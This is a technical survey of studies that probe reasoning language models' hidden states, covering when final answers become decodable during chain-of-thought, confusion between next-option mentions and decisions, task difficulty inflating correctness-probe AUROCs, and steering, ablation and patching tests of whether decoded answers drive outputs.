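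Token counts have a different drawback, which is that only the longer traces are left after, say, 5,000 tokens, and these can differ greatly from the full set. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* groups MATH-500 traces into tenths by length and reports that R1 was right on 93.3% of the traces in its best tenth but only 44.4% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right on 84.4% of its longest tenth, only a few points below its best. A plot of accuracy against tokens could therefore fall for R1 because the easier problems had dropped out, while Qwen3's stayed nearly flat. Comparing traces of similar length would reduce this problem.

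An average measured in tokens can rise while the same average measured as a percentage of the trace falls. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, ignoring brief changes of answer raised the average amount of text after GPT-OSS's last change from 284 to 361 tokens on multiple-choice questions, but lowered it from 35.7% to 31.2% of the trace. These averages appear to cover only traces with at least one change, so ignoring brief changes also removes traces that have no other changes. Among the remaining traces, long ones have more influence on the average in tokens, but all count equally in the average percentage.

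### A decision that appears at the close

Late readiness is harder to locate when a study has only a few cut points. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and reason about whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the decision and measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a case where the model spoke than to one where it stayed silent. Guessing would give 0.5, and a classifier that read only the conversation text reached 0.631.

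The probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning, statistically no better than the text classifier, and 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, so linear probes can detect this kind of decision early when it is present in a suitable form.

Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late. They probed only four positions in 196 cases, so the decision could have become decodable anywhere in the last quarter of the reasoning, and the 75% point comes after a different number of tokens in each case. The final probe may also be detecting a conclusion the model has already written, which they note is a risk for any probe at the end of reasoning, or detecting the decision just before the model outputs it.

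The low scores before that may partly reflect the type of probe, since a linear probe also did much worse than an attention probe on R1's traces. When Mendi and Bent stopped the reasoning halfway and forced a decision, 27.7% of decisions changed, compared with 40.3% when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text. The first half of the reasoning therefore already influenced the decision, even though the linear probe detected almost nothing at that point beyond what was in the conversation.

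## Probes that read the next option to be mentioned

A model has to compute "B" before writing it, so the hidden state just before the letter must carry it. A probe at that token can therefore output the right answer without detecting a decision. This was one possible reason Mendi and Bent's probe scored high at the end of the reasoning.

The same problem arises mid-trace whenever a model considers an option. Suppose the coat trace continues after "60" with "so C would be right without the till discount". Just before the letter C, the hidden state must encode C, although the model is rejecting that option. A probe that had learned to predict the next letter would output C here and B at the end, which would look as if the model had changed its answer.

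The signal can start a little earlier than the last token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen3-14B complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant", and internal features for "accountant" were already active at that point. Switching off such features made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly.

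### Two probes at the same token

To separate the two signals, Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same kind on the same hidden states. One predicts the option the model will name next, and the other predicts the final answer. They read both probes just before the model names an option that is not its final answer. The two targets always differ at that point, so a probe that detects only the next option can't score well on the final answer.

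Han and colleagues' main task was DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which a model works through rules to find the right one of about five candidates. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B solved the puzzles with their reasoning modes off, but were prompted to explain their working before an answer line. The researchers kept only correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. That left 353 puzzles for Qwen3.5-4B, about a third of those it solved, and 308 for Llama.

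The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is never the final answer at these positions, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the final answer would be right 1/(K − 1) of the time, and Han and colleagues use this higher figure for the next mention. Their measure is

gap = (next-mention accuracy − its chance level) − (final-answer accuracy − its chance level).

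| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |

The probes nearly always predicted which wrong candidate the model would mention next, but they gave almost no information about the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the pattern was the same at layers 20, 24 and 28 as at the last layer, 32, so it isn't limited to the layer that produces the next word.

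The final-answer probes beat chance by only a few points, and even that margin may come from detecting the next mention. A probe that detects which candidate the model will mention next can rule it out and guess among the rest, which would be right 23.4% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B and 24.4% for Llama. Both probes scored slightly lower than that. Han and colleagues do not account for this in their chance level for the final answer. On a larger set of 883 Qwen3.5-4B puzzles, which includes positions after the model has named the right candidate, they treat an accuracy of 23.2% as a weak final-answer signal because chance is 18.7%, but ruling out the next candidate would give 23.6%.

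They also followed the final-answer reading as Qwen3.5-4B approached its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model named its answer in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the name, accuracy fell to 38.9%, even though the answer was already in the text and the model certainly had it. The probe reads a single token, so a low score shows that it can't find the answer at that token, but the model may still have one. One-token linear probes failed in much the same way on R1 traces where an attention probe did well.

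### Planting the answer in the hidden states

A probe may also find nothing because it is too weak. To check this, Han and colleagues added the model's own representation of the correct candidate to the hidden states at the same positions, at three strengths, and retrained the final-answer probe each time.

| Strength of the added signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
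| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.7% |

With the final-answer signal planted at a tenth of full strength, the probe did better than it had on the untouched states of either model. Its low scores on those states are therefore not due to a general inability to detect a final-answer signal. But the test can't rule out a weaker signal, or one in another form, because the probe compares a hidden state with each candidate's representation and the planted signal has exactly the form it is built to detect. The model might instead store "the third candidate listed" rather than a name, or keep the answer at an earlier token, where it applied the deciding rule. Qwen3.5-4B's probes also favoured the next mention on a public set of logic puzzles (70.5% against 16.6%). There the probe missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so its low final-answer score is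 weaker evidence that the signal is absent.

Han and colleagues tried larger probes only on the hidden states from before the model starts its explanation, where they didn't help. The largest, with 6.3 million parameters, fitted up to 95.9% of its training examples, but no probe got more than 19.3% of the held-out examples right, where chance was 17.6%. A network of that size can memorise a small training set, so the poor held-out accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states lacked the answer.

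### The opposite result on exam questions

The order reversed when Han and colleagues switched to Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They trained the kind of attention probe that Boppana and colleagues had used, which reads the whole prefix, on MMLU-Redux and tested it on 467 other MMLU questions, including those the model got wrong. They now defined the next mention as the first option letter to appear within the next 64 tokens, and tested every position in the trace where that letter differed from the final answer. At those positions, a probe that detected only the coming letter would again get every final answer wrong.

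At layer 22, the final-answer probe was about 90% accurate, 62.8 percentage points better than always guessing the most common letter. The next-mention probe was about 52% accurate, 23.0 points better than the same kind of guess. At layer 31, the margins were 57.6 and 17.3 points. Han and colleagues fixed the rules for this MMLU comparison before generating its data, and the rules for the main DecisionDepth tests before training the probes, so the MMLU result deserves as much weight as those tests.

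The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing. Someone who knew the full trace but had to pick one letter per question could get 100% on the final answer but only 57.7% on the next mention. The comparison shows that the probes could decode both and that the final answer was much easier to predict, but it doesn't measure how much information the hidden states hold about each.

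Han and colleagues checked afterwards whether some of the final-answer score could come from text the model had already written. At positions before any option letter had appeared, the final-answer probe was still 40.2 points above the constant guess. On the 242 questions where they could compare positions before and after the model first named its final answer, accuracy was 73.1% before and 90.0% after. Repeating the most recent letter would have gained only 17.5 points. These checks look only for letters, though, and a trace can contain the answer "£50" well before it contains "B". A stricter check would also search the prefix for the content of each option.

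### Questions the model got wrong

Qwen3-8B answered 102 of the questions incorrectly. On these, the final-answer probe gave the model's wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time.

The published results for R1 and GPT-OSS don't include this test. A perfect detector of true options would match Qwen3-8B's final answer on about 78% of the 467 questions, but on none of these 102, where the final answer was wrong. The probe matched the final answer on most of the 102, so it can't be detecting only whether an option is true.

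There was reason to suspect that a probe might read the correct answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's worked solution to a school arithmetic problem and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the same model had to answer without working. Llama-3.1-8B's worked solutions were wrong on about 200 problems. For all but six of these, at least one insertion led to the right answer. This criterion is generous because they tried every token of the solution at every other layer. The model also sometimes responded to an insertion by writing out fresh working, so the inserted state may have prompted a new solution without containing the answer. Still, the result suggests that hidden states can contain information that leads to a correct answer the model doesn't give.

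When the Qwen3-8B probe's output differs from the model's answer, it is the correct letter 57% of the time, whereas an even spread over the other three letters would give a third. The correct letter is probably overrepresented because it is often the model's second choice.

The wrong-answer test can't distinguish a decision from an early impression that a false option is plausible. Han and colleagues also pool positions before and after the model's wrong answer first appears in the text, so some of the 79.8% may come from text that already contains the answer. The figure for the earlier positions alone would be more informative.

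### Why the two results differ

The DecisionDepth and MMLU experiments differ in the model, the task, the reasoning mode, the positions tested and the probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the attention probe. On DecisionDepth, the next-mention probes didn't train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their training loss, and for Qwen3-8B, one run at each layer finished with a higher loss than it started with. Han and colleagues were right to report no accuracies for either model on this task, because a probe that can't fit its own training examples provides no evidence about the hidden states.

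In the remaining combination, Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the two probes ranked in the same order as with Qwen3-8B. At layer 19, the final-answer probe's margin over its baseline was 35.6 points larger than the next-mention probe's. This result is exploratory because the researchers relaxed a rule after a training check failed. At layer 27, the average difference was 10.8 points, but they set that average aside because one of the three runs had a faulty final-answer probe and showed a large difference in the opposite direction.

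The probe results for Qwen3.5-4B therefore favour the next mention on DecisionDepth and the final answer on MMLU, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the reversal. The task and the probe are more likely causes. A model can often recall an MMLU answer but has to work out a DecisionDepth answer step by step, and Llama scored at chance on those puzzles when it answered directly. An attention probe can also find an answer at any earlier token, including those in the question. Running the one-token probe on the existing Qwen3-8B traces, at the same positions, would show how much the probe contributes to the reversal.

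Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce early decoding in R1's 7B distill, but didn't find it. A quarter of the way through the trace, their probe predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5% at the end. This is a weak challenge to the earlier work, because their probe pooled only 64 tokens, while Boppana and colleagues' probe read the full prefix. The distills were also poorly suited to showing an early rise, since probe accuracy for the 7B to 32B models in the earlier study stayed flat at first and climbed late. In addition, 330 of the 1,000 questions in Han and colleagues' test were excluded because the model gave no final letter within 4,096 tokens.

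In the same run, the probes again favoured the next option over the final answer (79.4% against 30.3%), but one of the controls failed. With shuffled next-option labels, the probe scored 42.6% when it should have scored about a third. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters come up next more often than others. Han and colleagues do not count this run as support for their main result.

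A similar problem ended an attempt with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU before any probes were trained. The model goes through the options from A to D and then states its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter it mentions mostly reflects alphabetical order.

They accept that an answer can be readable early on easy questions. They also accept that the commitment boundary described by Scalena and colleagues can exist even if a probe just before an option is mentioned reads the upcoming mention. They recommend training a next-mention probe alongside any final-answer probe at such positions. This takes little extra work, and on Qwen3-8B it strengthened the case for the final-answer probe.

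### Changing the next mention

Han and colleagues tried twice to find out whether these signals affect what Qwen3.5-4B writes. In the first attempt, they steered hidden states in the direction that made the probe favour another candidate. To check that the method worked, they applied it where the model was about to give its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. It did change the next word at 20 of 400 positions elsewhere, so the intervention had some effect on the model. They draw no conclusion from these results. The failure may be specific to their setup, since Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, often flipped answers by steering.

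In the second attempt, they replaced the whole layer-20 hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name in the same text. The model then named the other candidate next in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. They point out that this is largely expected, because the state just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it.

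The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases after the swap and in 0.3% without one, so on these puzzles the model could usually name a different candidate next and still reach the same answer. That fits the idea that the next mention and the final answer are separate signals. However, Han and colleagues ran this test only after the first had failed, and they hadn't decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

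### How far ahead hidden states reach

On DecisionDepth, a single hidden state revealed the answer only a few tokens before the model wrote it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-range signals across 12 tasks. Their probe takes one hidden state and predicts the final answer, the next eight tokens or the total length of the reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks.

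In one task, Parity, models must decide whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and they count through the sequence in their traces. The 7B model's probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, then 0.97 after the last. The probability from Qwen3-32B's probe rose similarly, to 0.94. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" horizon, but it is hard to avoid in this task. The last digit can flip the answer, so a model that counts one digit at a time can't know the answer any sooner, and Qwen3-32B did no better than guessing without reasoning.

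On commonsense questions and MMLU, probes could partly read the final answer within the first few tokens. These early readings were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they reflect a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out plan. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe reads only one token at one layer.

The rough impression was still useful for deciding when the model could answer without reasoning. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning when the probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems, and average accuracy over the 12 tasks fell by 0.03 points.

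The probes predicted even less of the upcoming text. In the 7B model, the probe's top five predictions included the actual token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The probe could predict further ahead on tasks such as Parity, where the traces follow a fixed pattern. Predictions of total trace length were mostly poor, except on tasks where it depends directly on input length.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar limit in ordinary text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, linear probes on three large open models did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, however, probes at the line break after the first line could often predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later.

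Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models switched when Ma and Rui instead replaced the state at the last word of the first line. The rhyme was decodable at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used the state there to choose its rhyme.

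## Probes that read how hard the problem is

Models get most easy problems right and most hard ones wrong, so a probe that predicts correctness instead of the answer itself can score well by recognising easy problems, without detecting anything about the reasoning.

Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

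Suppose a model answers half the problems in a benchmark correctly 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, split evenly between the halves, it gets 450 right and 50 wrong on the easy half, and 100 right and 400 wrong on the hard half. A probe that detects only difficulty gives a score of 0.9 to every attempt at an easy problem and 0.2 to every attempt at a hard one.

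| Correct attempt | Incorrect attempt | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 180,000 | 1 |
| Easy | Easy | 22,500 | ½ |
| Hard | Hard | 40,000 | ½ |
| Hard | Easy | 5,000 | 0 |

The AUROC is 211,250 / 247,500, or 0.85. Within any one problem, all attempts get the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The probe is also perfectly calibrated, since attempts with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. So good calibration is not evidence that a probe follows the reasoning.

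Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled score as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. If a study has one attempt per problem, λ is zero. More attempts hardly change this if the researchers still pool them. With 100 problems and equally many attempts at each, λ is at most 1%, so a probe that ranked attempts perfectly within each problem but randomly between problems would reach only 0.505.

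Pooling several models causes a similar problem. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), scores that treated every task as equally difficult still reached 0.715, because some models succeed more often than others.

### A prediction after four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found one of the earliest signals of correctness. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether Qwen3-8B's final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline using next-token entropy and prefix length reached at most 0.59. The probe used the pooled hidden states of the last four tokens before the point of prediction. The model attempted 1,500 MATH benchmark problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest, with a limit of 512 tokens. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances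 within a few tokens, and that on hard problems it often recognises a failing path but can't correct it.

David also scored the two halves separately. After four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. But Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe that only distinguished the two halves would reach 0.77 on the full set. Each half also contains problems of varying difficulty, with one attempt at each, so the signal within a half may also reflect difficulty.

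The token limit adds to the doubt. About 620 attempts were wrong, and 566 traces ran to the limit, most of them presumably without giving an answer, so the probe may largely have been predicting which problems need a long solution.

Hidden states contain information about difficulty before the trace begins. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, using competition problems whose difficulty ratings came from students' results. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. A classifier that used only the words of the question did worse on both, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 and 0.25 to 0.47 respectively.

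Success became harder to predict from the prompt when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. From the model's lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Longer reasoning may make success depend more on what happens during the trace. But a small neural network reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the fall comes from the linear probe's limits.

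Hidden states may represent difficulty differently in different subjects. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions and found that it also predicted success on other factual questions, but not on the maths problems in GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues found information about mathematical difficulty in hidden states when they trained probes on maths, so the trivia probe's failure on GSM8K shows only that it didn't transfer.

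### Many attempts at the same problem

Bulut tested for information beyond the problem's difficulty in two ways. The first was a preregistered experiment with two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. The baseline used only what was known before the trace began: the problem's difficulty level and topic, five statistics of its text, and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the trace, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token and how much its hidden states changed between tokens.

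On 33 held-out traces, the baseline predicted eventual success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the early measurements raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to +0.167, which shows no clear gain but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Bulut later tried windows of 128, 256, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and again found no clear gain. This evidence is weaker still, because only 13 traces were long enough for the 2,048-token window. The fifteen measurements also compress the hidden states heavily, so a probe trained on the full hidden states might have found more.

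The second test is more informative because it has many attempts at each problem. Bulut used a public collection of attempts by R1's 7B distill at 128 MATH problems, with 256 attempts per problem, and ran the text back through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states. A probe built using David's method reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, almost the same as David's 0.84.

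Bulut then scored the same probe within problems, on the 22 problems with a suitable mix of right and wrong solutions. Its AUROC was 0.496 after four tokens (interval 0.466 to 0.527) and stayed close to chance at all ten cut points, up to 512 tokens. This is unsurprising at the first cut point, because two attempts at the same problem that open with the same four tokens have identical hidden states there, so no probe could separate them.

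The reconstruction matches David's result only at the start. In David's experiment, the AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, whereas Bulut's pooled figure fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. Bulut suggests that the probe detects information from the prompt that fades as the model writes. That doesn't explain why David's signal lasted. David used a different model, and David's 512-token limit may have made failure easier to predict. Bulut's result shows that difficulty can produce a score like David's after four tokens, but not whether it explains David's later scores.

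Difficulty can also account for high scores on a much larger set. Bulut used the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one attempt, to predict whether each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 was right. These predictions scored 0.873 without using the question or the trace, while published probes of hidden states score between 0.79 and 0.95. The probes' scores alone therefore can't rule out that they detect difficulty, though the comparison doesn't prove that they do.

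### Signals within a problem

A probe trained across problems might mostly learn their difficulty and miss a signal within each problem. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and retrained the probe. It was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem found a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, failed attempts were a quarter to a sixth as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

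Rushed answers also seem to explain a stronger result. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On a first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens.

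On a second set, chosen to test difficulty, the probe reached 0.683, and a baseline of token confidence and facts about the question reached 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement just included zero. However, in 73 held-out pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), which the question's difficulty can't explain.

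The signal was also in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies got 75% of the same pairs right using the prompt and the same 48 tokens. In a later check on all 237 pairs, Kirin found that the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer arrived first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may therefore detect that the model is about to answer too soon. The within-question test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model, so the finding so far rests on one model and one kind of puzzle.

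Finished attempts give a clearer signal. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared programs that diffusion models wrote for the same task. These models generate text by repeatedly filling in a partly masked sequence. Across six models, probes separated passing programs from failing ones with peak AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81. In a later test on one of the models, the probe scored 0.842, but the uncertainty in the model's own predictions scored 0.838. The probe figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer on the same data.

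The timing fits results that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) obtained without probes in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. They measured how certain five reasoning models were of each token. On average over three benchmarks, certainty was better at identifying which questions a model would answer correctly than at picking out the correct answers among several to the same question. This held for every model and every measure of certainty. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

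A model's stated confidence may also reflect more than the question's difficulty. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74 among questions that the same number of other models had solved. This controls for difficulty less tightly than comparing attempts at one question, because three other models can sort questions into only four levels of difficulty.

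### What correctness probes miss

Several other correctness probes have had only partial checks for difficulty. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted whether Qwen2.5-3B's answer would be right from the hidden state after its first reasoning step, with an AUROC of 0.79. A classifier that used the text of that step reached 0.59, and they conclude that the model conceals its awareness of errors. But the hidden state can carry information from the question, which the text classifier apparently didn't have, so difficulty could explain the gap without any concealment.

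Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, but only with a probe on complete traces. In four ordinary language models, wrong traces got higher error scores than correct ones, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, these differences would give AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, well below the 0.95 they report for complete traces across problems. In R1's 7B distill, correct traces got higher error scores than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

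Zhang and colleagues use a probe that scores several intermediate answers in each trace, and some traces contain both right and wrong ones. This is a partial safeguard, because a probe that detected only difficulty couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within a trace. But they don't report how well their probe does this, and their pooled AUROCs, which exceed 0.9 for one model on AIME competition problems, could still come partly from difficulty.

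They also used the probe to stop traces early and saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. This isn't decisive either, because a probe that detected only difficulty could save tokens too. It would stop easy problems at their first intermediate answer, which is often right, and let hard ones continue. Between one intermediate answer and the next, the probe's accuracy rose noticeably in the last tenth of the text, which is better evidence. The problem is no easier at that point, so the rise probably reflects the reasoning.

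Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined which errors a correctness probe catches. On hard maths problems, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while a classifier using eleven features of the trace's text reached 0.78 and 0.77. After the researchers removed what they could predict from difficulty, trace length and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. They used the datasets' difficulty ratings, which may differ from what is difficult for Qwen3. With at least four traces per problem, they could also have compared attempts at the same problem.

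They then sampled continuations from points along each wrong trace and sorted the traces by where success stopped being likely. These are the shares of wrong traces that Qwen3-8B's probe missed, by giving them at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Kind of wrong trace | Missed |
|---|---|
| Almost no continuation succeeds, even from the start | 80% |
| Almost none succeeds after a particular step | 81% |
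| Some still succeed at every point checked | 47% |

A probe that detected only difficulty would do best on the first group, which contains the problems the model almost never solves. This probe missed more of those than of the near misses in the last row, so it must also detect something else. It may respond to how settled the reasoning looks at the end, which would make confident wrong solutions hard to catch.

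Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-4B to find the step that made a trace unrecoverable. It came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length alone. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. The labels may partly explain this, since the researchers located the failing step from a few continuations at every second step.

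### Ready by the probe, wrong when forced

The difficulty problem directly affects correctness scores and any measure of readiness based on them. Suppose a rule calls an answer ready when a correctness probe reaches 0.85. Suppose also that the model solves the coat problem in nine attempts out of ten and a harder problem in two out of ten, and that the probe detects only this difference in success rate.

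| Cut point | Probe's score | Verdict | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat problem, before any reasoning | 0.9 | Ready | C (wrong) |
| Coat problem, after "60" | 0.9 | Ready | C (wrong) |
| Coat problem, after "50" | 0.9 | Ready | B (right) |
| Hard problem, just after the right answer | 0.2 | Not ready | Right |

In the first two rows, the probe's forecast is good because nine traces in ten will end on B. But the model hasn't yet subtracted the £10. A researcher who saw only the disagreement might conclude that the model already had its answer and the forcing suffix failed to elicit it.

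Free continuations wouldn't settle the matter, because the model can do the remaining work after the cut. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts, as Wang and Zhu did, and gave both the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of 178 model-problem pairs met Bulut's criteria for a prefix that made possible a solution fresh attempts could not reach. Prefixes could still save work, since continuing succeeded more often than starting again in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison of long prefixes.

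A probe that predicts the answer can't succeed on difficulty alone. Knowing that the coat problem is easy doesn't help to choose B over the other letters, and on questions Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe usually predicted the model's own wrong answer. But the probe's confidence in that answer may still track difficulty. If its top letter is usually right on easy questions, training raises its confidence there, and that confidence could pass 95%, the threshold Boppana and colleagues used for early stopping, before the reasoning had contributed anything. To check this, a researcher could sample many traces for one question and see whether the probe becomes confident sooner in the traces that reach their answer sooner.

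## Testing whether the decoded answer drives the output

When a probe outputs B on the unfinished coat trace, it may be reading something correlated with the answer that the model doesn't use. A better probe can't rule this out, because it still only reads the hidden states. Changing the hidden states can help, because if the model uses what the probe reads, the final answer should change too.

Some information can be decoded from hidden states without affecting the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues on a language model's moral judgments. A linear probe could decode how a case was framed, but the framing had no measurable effect on the verdict, which depended on an almost perpendicular direction in the hidden states.

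### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers change hidden states in three main ways. Here h is the hidden state at one token and layer, w is a vector that points towards some answer, and d is a vector of length one.

- Steering adds a multiple of the vector: h becomes h + αw.
- Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along d: h becomes h − (h·d)d.
- Patching replaces h with a hidden state from another run.

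On the coat trace, a researcher could steer the hidden state towards C and check whether the model answers C, or ablate the direction for B and check whether it still answers B. The researcher could also patch in a hidden state from a trace that omitted the till discount. The corruption test around the commitment boundary instead changed numbers in the text, which alters both what the model can read and what it has computed.

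### Steering from a probe read before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, combined a probe with steering. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are ordinary chat models that were prompted to reason step by step. The four tasks had yes-or-no answers: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from clues about the order of some objects.

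To build the probe, they took the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning and averaged it separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference, a vector w, serves as both probe and steering direction. They shuffled which letter stood for "yes", so w couldn't simply encode a letter.

They also replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers per model and task, once with dots and once with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives ranges over the five models:

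| Task | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The high scores don't come from detecting the correct answer. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted Qwen 2.5 7B's own answers with an AUROC of 1.000. The model got 87% of those questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUROC of about 0.9.

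But the same task shows that a model isn't necessarily committed to an answer that a probe can decode. The probes predicted the anachronism answers almost perfectly, yet inserting reasoning for the opposite answer changed more than half of them in every model. The early predictions usually held because the models would rarely have written such reasoning themselves.

The dots amount to a forced answer at the start of the trace, because the text after them reads "So the best answer is:". On logical deduction, this forced answer matched the final one at least 80% of the time, although the probe did poorly at almost the same point. The comparison favours forcing because it covers only questions the model had answered correctly. Still, it suggests that Cox and colleagues may be too quick to conclude from the low AUROC that the models work out these answers during the reasoning, since a linear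 probe on one token may have missed them.

### What steering changed

Cox and colleagues then added αw at one layer for every token the model generated, to steer it away from answers it had originally got right. This flipped the answer in over 50% of cases.

That figure means little alone, because a model that was only guessing would also flip half its answers to yes-or-no questions. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to w, which flipped up to about half of the answers. Steering along w flipped more for every model and task. The difference was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where random vectors flipped the fewest answers. The control also included questions the model had got wrong, where its answers were probably less stable, so if anything the comparison understates the effect of w.

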